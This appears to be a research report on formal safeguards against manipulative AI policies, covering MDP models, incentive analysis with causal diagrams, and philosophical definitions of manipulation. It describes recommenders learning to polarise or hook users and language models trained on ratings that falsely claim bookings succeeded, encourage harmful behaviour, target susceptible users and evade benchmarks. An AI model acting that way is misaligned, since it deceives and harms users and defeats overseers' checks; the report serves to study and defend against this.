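# Formal safeguards against manipulative policies in interactive AI systems

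## What a formal safeguard against manipulation has to specify

A formal safeguard against manipulation consists of a mathematical condition on how an AI system may behave towards a person, a way to enforce that condition, and a claim about what enforcing it guarantees. Researchers have proposed such safeguards mainly for recommenders, which pick the videos, posts or articles a person sees next, and for conversational assistants. Both act on the same person repeatedly, and developers often train them on that person's responses, such as clicks, viewing time and ratings.

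Those responses can improve because the system has become better at serving the person or because the person has become easier to serve. As Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, the usual measures of engagement don't distinguish these cases. A recommender that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. Here, influence means any change that a system causes in a person, good or bad. Manipulation is the influence that a safeguard should prevent, and exactly where it begins is disputed.

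### Policies, states and rewards

Most of the formal work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such transition. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past.

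A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Running a policy for H steps produces a sequence of states and rewards. This sequence is partly random, so training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)]. Many versions also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

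In a recommender, the person is the environment that the system acts on. *PrefRec* (2022), a paper on recommenders that pursue long-term engagement, includes in the state both fixed facts, such as age and gender, and changing ones, such as how often the user likes or reposts things. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes another common choice, a table of recent clicks by topic and time window. Such a table records behaviour but leaves out most of the user state, meaning the beliefs, preferences, moods and habits that produce the behaviour and can themselves change.

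Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for what the person cares about. It also needs an arrow from the recommendations to that variable, because what people read can change their interests.

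Later formalisms explicitly include the person in the state. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes the interaction by a joint state made up of the outside world, the AI system's internal state and the person's internal state, and no party has access to all of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a "cognitive state" that covers anything affecting how the person evaluates events. Once the person is part of the state, changing the person is a transition like any other, and the definition of an MDP does not prohibit it.

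### A recommender with two kinds of item

This invented example, far simpler than any real recommender, shows what a reward-maximising system does when such a transition is possible. A recommender interacts with one user for five steps, recommending either a useful item or bait at each step. The user is either "balanced" or "hooked" and starts out balanced.

| User state | Item | Reward | User state afterwards |
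|---|---|---|---|
| balanced | useful | 1 | balanced |
| balanced | bait | 0.5 | hooked |
| hooked | useful | 1 | hooked |
| hooked | bait | 2 | hooked |

Always recommending useful items earns 5. Always recommending bait earns 0.5 at the first step and 2 at each of the other four, for a total of 8.5.

Working backwards from the last step shows that no policy earns more than 8.5. With a hooked user, bait beats a useful item at every step, so each remaining step is worth 2. With a balanced user and one step left, a useful item earns 1 and bait earns 0.5. With two steps left, two useful items earn 2, while bait twice earns 2.5. With three left, bait throughout earns 4.5, while delaying it by one step earns 3.5. Each further step of delay lowers the total by another 1, so with five steps left the best policy is to hook the user immediately.

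The designer of this recommender never wrote "hook the user" into the reward. Hooking the user initially earns half a point less than recommending a useful item, but it earns an extra point at each of the next four steps.

### Definition, model, enforcement

Ruling this policy out formally requires a statement of which influence the system may not exert, a model of how people change in response to the system, and a method that keeps the system's policy within the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper on AI systems in general, describes the closest published parallel. It calls for a safety specification, a world model, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Work on manipulation usually goes beyond checking a finished system and intervenes in what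 the system learns or does, so "enforcement" is a better name than "verification" for the third component.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) is a proposal for companion chatbots that specifies all of these parts. It sorts a user's relationship with the chatbot into five stages, from purely instrumental use to the displacement of human relationships. The definition of forbidden influence is a threshold on this scale, and every stage at or above it counts as harmful. The model of the person is a set of candidate response models, each giving the probability that a certain kind of reply moves the user up or down a stage. Enforcement happens at every turn. The chatbot may use a kind of reply only if at least one plan of future replies begins with it and keeps the probability of reaching a harmful stage below a fixed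 tolerance under every candidate model. Picano and Niyato tested the planner on simulated users and used real messages only in a separate test of how well software can detect the cues that indicate a user's stage.

Each part could have been quite different. For example, a definition that uses a threshold on stages concerns the user's final state, whereas *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its method, as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. A rule based only on the final belief treats someone persuaded by a good argument the same as someone tricked into the same belief.

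Models of how people change range from a single assumption to predictors learned from data. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a mathematical analysis, assumes that each recommendation makes the recommended item more appealing to that user later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead train a network on records of past interactions and use it to simulate how preferences would shift under an undeployed recommender. Their network predicted the shifts almost as well as a method given the true dynamics, though here too the users were simulated.

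Enforcement can start in training. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes the training objective so that the system gets no credit for reward it obtains by changing protected parts of the person, such as political beliefs. A designer can also keep the objective and constrain the states into which the system may bring the user. Bajcsy and Fisac argue for constraints where the stakes are high, because an objective trades one good off against another and some human needs should not be traded off. Their method is a safety filter that monitors the system's intended actions at runtime and modifies those that would lead to a violation later.

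### Where a guarantee breaks

A guarantee of this kind can fail through its definition, its model or its enforcement, as the recommender with two kinds of item shows. Suppose the definition forbids making the user hooked, but bait also makes people anxious and the model has no state for anxiety. A proof that the user never becomes hooked does not rule out anxiety. Or suppose the definition and the model are both right, and the designer enforces the rule with a penalty of 3 for hooking the user. Over five steps, bait earns 5.5 after the penalty and useful items earn 5, so the policy still chooses bait. A penalty of 4 is enough to prevent this over five steps but not over ten, when bait earns 18.5 before the penalty and useful items earn 10.

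Errors in the model of the person are harder to notice because the proof itself contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model for n steps should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the invented example, the policy that recommends only useful items provably never hooks anyone in the model. With a 10% chance of model error at each step, the guaranteed probability that this holds in the real world for five steps is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With a 1% chance of error per step, it falls to about 37% after a hundred steps, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day can soon reach a hundred turns.

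Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of a person can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for every one of them. The candidate models in Picano and Niyato's chatbot follow the same idea. The difficulty is then choosing a set that includes what the person actually does. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) addresses exactly this problem in robotics, with a vehicle meeting a pedestrian as its running example. Earlier work had shown that a filter of this type guarantees safety if the other party's real action always falls inside the predicted set. The 2026 paper drops that assumption and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. Widening the set helps, but it makes the system more cautious, and Bajcsy and Fisac report that worst-case assumptions about people have often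 produced overly cautious machines even in ordinary encounters.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) criticizes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on this point, arguing that verification relative to a given model misses cases where the AI system's own beliefs are wrong and stay wrong. In its account, an agent that keeps underestimating the risk of detection can settle on deception, and the deceptive policy will then pass as optimal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their surroundings as a research goal and calls them challenging to construct.

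Experience outside simulation supports the same conclusion. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a framework in which a second model checks a language model's candidate replies against explicit constraints and can filter, redirect or regenerate them. They have used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming conflicts in schools. They claim no absolute guarantee, citing two problems that lie outside the enforcement step: the system's estimate of the interaction's state is uncertain, and social norms are hard to turn into criteria that software can check.

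### Why "never influence the user" fails as a rule

Forbidding all influence would avoid the difficulty of defining manipulation. This would work at least in the invented example, where the rule would permit useful items because they don't change the user, and exclude bait because it does.

A ban on influence would make a mathematics tutor useless. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider a system that learns how to order exercises so that students learn more. A student who thinks that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖ has a false belief that the tutor exists to change, and the student may well have asked for that change. The problem is not limited to tutors, since almost any system in contact with people influences them somehow. This report uses "counsel" to mean influence through information or advice that a person has good reason to welcome, and a workable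 safeguard has to allow it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalised a ban on influencing a person's evaluations to see which policies it would still allow. They required the evaluations to develop exactly as they would under a system that never acts, then looked for the policy that maximised reward within that constraint. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy was to do nothing.

The tutor example also shows that the numbers in an MDP are not enough to determine which influence is bad. We can rename "balanced" as "cannot add fractions" and "hooked" as "can add fractions". The useful item becomes an easy drill, and the bait becomes a demanding lesson that earns little while the student is struggling and much more once the student has understood. Every entry in the table stays the same, as do the totals of 5 and 8.5. The reward-maximising policy still changes the student permanently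 at the first opportunity, but now everyone wants it to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the influence in their own examples look desirable without changing the mathematical structure. Someone therefore has to supply the judgement from outside the MDP, either by saying which states of a person are bad or by providing a test for the ways a person's state is changed.

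## When a system has an incentive to change its user

The recommender with two kinds of item had a complete table of rewards, so we could work out with simple arithmetic that it would hook the user. Nobody has such a table for a real recommender or chatbot, but designers usually know roughly what affects what, for instance that posts affect a user's mood, which in turn affects clicks. This can be enough to tell whether a system could gain anything by changing its user.

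### The path test

A causal influence diagram is a graph of what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) builds it from three kinds of node: the system's decisions, the rewards it receives (called utilities), and all other variables. An arrow means one variable directly affects another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the system observes before deciding. The arrows cannot form loops, so a variable that changes over time gets one node per time step.

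One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests, but not to use polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable.

An instrumental control incentive is present when a system can change its reward by way of its effect on a given variable. To make this exact, take a system that follows an optimal policy, and pick some other decision d that it could have made. Now give the variable X the value that it would have had under d, while leaving the system's actual decision in place everywhere else. Call the resulting reward U_{X_d} and the ordinary reward U. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

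E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_{π*}[U | o],

where o is what the system has observed. In the recommender, this compares the clicks that the chosen posts really get with the clicks that the same posts would get from a user whose opinions other posts had shaped.

Checking the inequality requires numbers, but Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that uses only the diagram. A diagram allows an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path, following the arrows, from the decision through X to a utility. If no such path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value under d as under the actual decision. If none leads from X to a utility, changing X does not affect the reward. Either way, the two expectations are equal. If there is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility, one can choose the functions behind the arrows so that the expectations differ.

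If there is no path, the system therefore has no such incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The user's opinions after reading the posts lie on such a path, but her original opinions don't. The system might earn more if she had started with different opinions, but it can't change what she thought before it showed her anything.

The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, so we treat the choice of the five-step recommender's whole policy as one decision. The policy determines the first item, which affects the user state at the second step, which in turn affects the second reward. The diagram therefore allows an incentive on the user state, and the table of rewards shows that the incentive is present. The optimal policy recommends bait at every step and earns 8.5. If the system had recommended only useful items, the user would have stayed balanced. Five bait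 recommendations to a user who stays balanced earn only 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so 6 of the 8.5 points come from the change in the user.

The path doesn't show how strong the incentive is, or whether the change is good for the user. A mathematics tutor has the same path as the recommender. The definition also excludes side effects. If bait makes people anxious but anxiety has no effect on clicks, the system has no incentive to make them anxious, even though it does.

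The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described an older and less formal version of the idea in *User maximization* (2016). He wrote that if an AI system chooses whatever maximises some quantity X, and X includes an interaction with the user, then the designer has told the system to optimise the user. His example is a system that maximises the probability of carrying out the user's instructions. Suppose the user wants a whole book translated, which the system manages 60% of the time, but would accept one chapter, which it manages 95% of the time. Persuading the user to ask for only the chapter then raises the score by 35 percentage points. The gain disappears if the designer treats the instructions as a constant outside the formula, which in a diagram is a node that no arrow from the decision can reach.

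Some plausible countermeasures also leave this path in place. One proposal for training systems on human feedback gives the human a second AI system as a helper, which points out errors or warns of attempted manipulation. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, note that the human's preferences still lie on the path from the system's behaviour to the feedback. The helper may make manipulation harder, but the system still has an incentive to manipulate the human, and it now has an incentive to deceive the helper as well.

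### User tampering in a simulated news feed

The test's result depends on which variables the diagram includes. Kasirzadeh and Evans start from the diagram that a standard MDP for news recommendation suggests, with nodes only for the recommendations, the record of recent clicks and the rewards. Every path from a recommendation to a reward runs through the click record, which the designer wants the system to affect, so the diagram shows no problem. Adding the user's interests, the hidden variable from the example of Alice and Bob, creates a second path: recommendation → interests → later clicks → reward.

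Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this route user tampering, which is related to what Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. They call tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's interests. A trained system "exploits" it if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests.

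They simulated a recommender to see whether a learning algorithm would exploit this incentive. The recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row and earns one point per click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each simulated user has a click probability for each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two. An article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards, up to a maximum probability given in the main text as 0.75. This rule simplifies a finding from social media research that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

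For the strong left user, a right-wing article initially gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one. Once the user is fully polarised, each left-wing article gets 0.35 more expected clicks than it did at the start. As with bait, accepting fewer clicks early leads to more clicks overall if enough steps remain.

They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much total reward each action leads to in each state. With left-wing users, the learned policy spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they did click on. With right-wing users, the policy did the same with left and right swapped. The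 recommender could not polarise the centrist user in this simulation, and it recommended articles that matched that user's initial preferences. The policy went through the same three phases with partisan users it had not been trained on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find a polarising effect without any hint from the designer and build its policy around it. It can't show that real news feeds polarise anyone, because the effect was written into the simulation. The learned policy earned only slightly more reward than a crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further reason for concern, because repeated training runs converged on the tampering policy even though a safer one was about as good. But the comparison policy also polarises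 partisan users, since on average about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, don't work for recommenders that change their users. In reward tampering, the reward function has an intended setting that doesn't depend on the system's actions, and the system corrupts its own estimate of that setting. A recommender's reward function stays fixed at one point per click, but the user changes, and there is no unaffected version of the user's interests to go back to.

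Several of the remedies also assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on the next state the system observes. In a recommender, the user's interests would then have no effect on the recorded clicks, so the system could not learn what the user likes. One remedy avoids this assumption by having the designer model the user's preferences separately and reward the system for the clicks that the model predicts. But the model is hard to keep up to date. If a user becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, a system with an outdated model will keep recommending little about politics. If the model learns from the user's latest clicks, its predictions will again reflect the system's own influence on the user.

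### Language models trained on users' ratings

A chatbot can affect its user in many more ways than by choosing among three sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. Each conversation received a positive or negative rating, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot app. Training then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated. The conversations took place in four environments.

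| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs, and likes replies that support it | To encourage the user |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives higher ratings after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
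| Political-questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Some of this behavior does not involve changing the user. In therapy-talk, the user wants encouragement before the conversation starts, and the model only has to appeal to that wish. Williams and colleagues therefore prefer the term "feedback gaming" and would reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values. The other environments are closer to what the path test is meant to detect. A false claim about a booking changes the user's belief, which leads to the good rating. In action-advice the path is longer, because the reply affects what the user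 does, and that experience affects later ratings.

In the first experiments, all simulated users rewarded harmful replies in their ratings. This is least realistic for therapy-talk, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the users reward sound advice. The remaining minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded harmful replies. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. It also learned to do this when the two groups differed in other ways, so the result did not depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it.

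Such narrow targeting is hard to notice from outside. On standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the model before training. Adding conventional safety data made the benchmarks more misleading, because it improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

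Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking-assistance setting, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as harmful.

No real person took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated ratings don't represent users in general and that the action-advice set-up is unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small share of real users rate replies this way. That is plausible, but the experiments don't measure how many do. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

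Later work has concentrated on sycophancy, and it is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from training on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an early finding of sycophancy in models without any such training, and a failure to replicate it on OpenAI's models. It also describes ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark in which 11 models sided with the user in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever party the user was. The human preference data sets used for training rewarded this kind of deference, so the problem isn't limited to training on users' own ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports the two effects on users named in its title. If dependent users also give better ratings, training on those ratings has the same structure as the recommender that profits from hooked users.

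### A platform that knows more than its customers

Economists have studied a similar incentive in online shops. *A model of behavioral manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), a Brookings Institution working paper, examines when a platform's data on its customers helps or harms them. A version appeared in a journal as *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025).

In their model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a time and sets the price. Each product is worth either 1 or 0 to the user, who learns about it by using it. A worthless product normally produces bad news sooner or later, which proves that it is worthless. But some worthless products are "glossy", which means an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides the bad news for a while. The user knows that glossy products exist, but not which ones they are. The platform knows which ones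 are glossy because it has data on similar users. The user doesn't realize this, so she draws no conclusions from what it offers her. She is otherwise fully rational.

Suppose a user gives every product a 50% chance of being worth 1, and half of the worthless products are glossy. She is willing to pay 0.5, and the platform charges that price. But the platform knows that a glossy product is worthless, and that a product without gloss is worth 1 with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. If it offers her the product without gloss, she gains 0.17 on average at the starting price. If it offers her the glossy one, she loses 0.5. Because no bad news arrives, she then becomes more confident in the product, and the platform raises the price.

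The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the user soon discovers the truth and stops paying, so the platform does better by steering her towards good products, and its extra knowledge benefits her. If the gloss lasts, a glossy product brings in money for a long time with little risk of bad news, and on balance the platform's knowledge leaves her worse off. A larger range of products then harms her further, because the platform has more glossy products to choose from. Its profits go up whether the gloss lasts or not.

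The harm depends on the user being unaware of what the platform knows. If she were aware of it, she could treat an offer of any product other than the one she rates highest as a sign of manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this response can be part of an equilibrium in which the platform cannot use its information.

### From incentive to behaviour

In the shopping model, the same path runs from the platform's offer through the user's belief to the price, whether the platform is helping or exploiting her. A path can also have no effect, as with the centrist user whom the recommender could not polarise. Ward and colleagues find the incentive in any system that learns from people's feedback, but they consider it unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

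Even when manipulation would increase a system's reward, training may fail to discover it. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used the basic form of Q-learning, which provably converges to the optimal policy. The neural-network version, which is more practical at industrial scale, might have settled on a good and harmless policy instead. Williams and colleagues were not certain that their model would find the harmful replies, since it had to come across them through random variation and despite its safety training. It still found them, so a weak search is not much of a safeguard. Whether such a system also intends the influence is a separate question, because *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats intention as a matter of the system's reasons for choosing its policy.

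The incentive also depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards count. If the recommender with two kinds of item runs for a single step, there is no path through the user state, because the user changes only after the single reward has arrived. With two steps the path exists, and bait already increases the total reward. Discounting later rewards has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. Over five steps, the best policy hooks the user only if each step's reward counts for more than about 34% as much as the previous step's.

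A short-sighted system can still be unsafe, although the example might suggest otherwise. The example artificially assumes that the user changes only after each reward, whereas people usually read a post before they decide whether to like it. As Ward and colleagues point out, the post can therefore affect their mood in time to affect the like. The incentive exists even in a single step, but it is stronger over longer interactions. The harmful behaviour also appeared in therapy-talk conversations, which contained only one reply from the model.

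Longer horizons allow strategies that lower reward at first, such as spending a quarter of a session on articles the user rarely clicks on. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a recommender that nudges people into a long video series, where the sunk cost fallacy keeps them watching. However, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm when they tried horizons of up to ten steps instead of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve.

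## How manipulation differs from persuasion, deception and coercion

A safeguard also needs a definition of manipulation, because the path test can't distinguish a mathematics tutor from a recommender that hooks its users. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, usually by contrasting manipulation with persuasion, coercion and deception.

### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that customers shop later in summer, so staying late would bring in more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, because she openly gives her staff a reason and they can still say no. If she threatens to dismiss anyone who goes home on time, she coerces those who can't afford to lose the job, since staying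 late is their only acceptable option. But they still understand their situation, and giving in is their own decision.

On this view, manipulation interferes with the decision itself. In one borderline case, Uber's ride-hailing app told drivers who were about to stop work that they were $10 away from making $330. The target was arbitrary, but people like to reach a goal once they are close to it. The message gave the drivers no good reason to continue, though they were still free to go home.

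Software can also restrict options without threatening anyone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people who depend on a search engine can choose only among the results it shows. If it hides some results to serve its own objective, it has a kind of coercive power over its users.

Deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief, which doesn't require a false statement. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein gives the example of a seller who truthfully says that dozens of customers are satisfied with a pain medication, although there is no evidence that it works. Manipulation doesn't require a false belief either. Susser and colleagues imagine that you plan to spend the evening drinking, although you worry about your weight and agree that you shouldn't. Your friends share articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing that you will probably see them, and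 you decide not to drink. Even if the articles are accurate and the decision is a good one, Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because you don't know that your friends planned it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues accordingly treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The philosopher Robert Noggle surveys competing accounts of manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow if taken literally, because it covers little besides subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. The target of an exaggerated sales pitch, for example, still thinks about what to do. The idea is too broad if it means any non-rational influence, since that includes dressing up for a job interview, which tells the interviewer little about what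 the candidate is like from day to day.

Susser and colleagues use awareness instead of rationality as the test for manipulation. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. They contrast the shared articles with a case in which other friends keep showing you fine martinis until you give in. Drinking is a worse decision than staying sober, but you could see what your friends were doing and weigh it, so they did not manipulate you.

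In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, and these are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while planning his ruin, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, whose intention is obvious.

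On the trickery account, a version of which Noggle defended in 1996, to manipulate people is to try to lead them into faulty states of mind. A state of mind is faulty if a belief is false, an emotion doesn't suit the situation, or attention goes to something that doesn't matter for the choice. This account counts open guilt trips as manipulation, provided that the guilt is excessive. Its supporters disagree about whether the state of mind has to be faulty in fact or faulty in the manipulator's own view. If a man sincerely believes a false health scare and frightens his sister with it, he may have manipulated her on the first view, but he hasn't on the second.

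Trickery doesn't explain nagging either, because the parent who finally buys the phone need not have any false beliefs. Other philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion. In an early example, a patient takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation works this way, and a definition based on pressure alone would leave out Iago, who manipulates Othello by tricking him.

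Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both cause mistakes. Trickery causes a faulty state of mind, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. Pressure probably doesn't always work this way, since the parent may reasonably decide that buying the phone is worth it for a quiet evening.

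### Manipulation without a mind

Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator wants something. Noggle considers an algorithm that tries different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever most increases purchases, votes or time on the platform. It could end up with features we would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them deliberately. If manipulation requires an intention and the algorithm has none, then the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, however bad the effect.

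One way to avoid this conclusion is to drop the requirement of intention. Cardiff University's post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives an example that makes this difficult. Someone triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The effect bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. The post still favours an intention-free view, but accepts that it needs an extra condition to exclude such cases.

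Another option is to require less than a full intention, since even people may manipulate without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Michael Klenk argues that the fault is carelessness, because manipulators don't care whether their method shows people a reason to do what the manipulator wants. This applies easily to a recommender that maximises clicks, because a click counts the same whether or not the user had a good reason for it. Designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour could also be responsible.

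*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the person affected and classifies their behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it. A technology without intentions can therefore manipulate people. An enforcer would not need to establish whether the system has a mind, but would need a theory of injustice.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger compare definitions of manipulation for AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The first version of their paper, put online in 2023, also proposed defining a system as manipulative if it behaved as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, and did so intentionally and covertly. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) used this definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to suggest clearer wording for European law. The abstract of the published version of Carroll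 and colleagues' paper no longer proposes a definition.

The incentive condition excludes side effects that bring the system no reward, and the path test can help check for an incentive. If a definition omits the condition, it may count any system that happens to upset someone as manipulative. But the condition can also exclude manipulative behaviour by language models. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a model can learn such behaviour by imitating novels and other text that contains it. The model was rewarded for predicting text, and changing a reader's mind may not have increased that reward.

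Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll, Chan and colleagues define intent by behaviour, so a system doesn't need a mind to have it. A system has intent if we can understand its behaviour as the result of planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. Franklin and colleagues list more specific conditions from earlier work: the system has other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

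The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings is a good candidate for intent in this sense, because it is unlikely to have singled out the susceptible users by chance. Usually the evidence is less clear. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. A system may also represent the world in concepts unlike ours, so that we would not recognize its plans to change someone's mind.

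Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by its covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If people know about the influence, it is persuasion when they agree to it and coercion when they don't. But people can be unaware of many things, including how the system chooses its actions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating at all. Few users know how a news feed ranks posts, so if that kind of ignorance were enough, nearly every recommendation would be covert.

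Franklin and colleagues favour separate checks for whether people notice an attempt to influence them, understand how it works and know what it does to their decisions or values. Someone can easily pass the first check and fail the others. A shopper may know that an advertisement is meant to sell her shoes but not that it appeared because she seemed lonely. Franklin and colleagues consider covertness a useful proxy for manipulation but warn against relying on it strictly, because guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert.

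Harm is the only one of the four axes that directly separates the tutor from the recommender. To measure it, we need to know what the person would have been like without the system, but for a recommender, "without" could mean random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. The comparison also requires a value judgement. Some users would become more politically extreme on their own, and people will disagree about whether a system harms them by preventing this.

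A platform could instead ask people what they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on it next month. This still requires value judgements, because the platform may profit from ignoring the answer, and some of what people want may be unethical to provide.

If a definition requires harm, friends who share articles about calories do not count as manipulating you. Many philosophers would find this too lenient, since they consider even well-meant manipulation wrong to some extent. Sunstein prefers to define manipulation before judging it, and accepts that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient. But if the definition leaves out harm, a safeguard that blocks all manipulation will also block some influence that most people would approve of.

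### Five test cases

The following five cases show where the definitions disagree.

- A man doesn't want his sister to take a flight. He tells her about recent plane crashes, all of which really happened, without mentioning why he brings them up.
- A father asks his adult daughter to visit him. He reminds her that he raised her, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. This is adapted from Sunstein.
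- A government requires frightening pictures of ill smokers on cigarette packets.
- A government makes everyone an organ donor unless they opt out, which is easy to do. It announces the change, but many people never think about it.
- During training, the recommender with two kinds of item chooses at random and happens to show bait to a balanced user, who becomes hooked. It later learns to recommend only useful items and never does this again.

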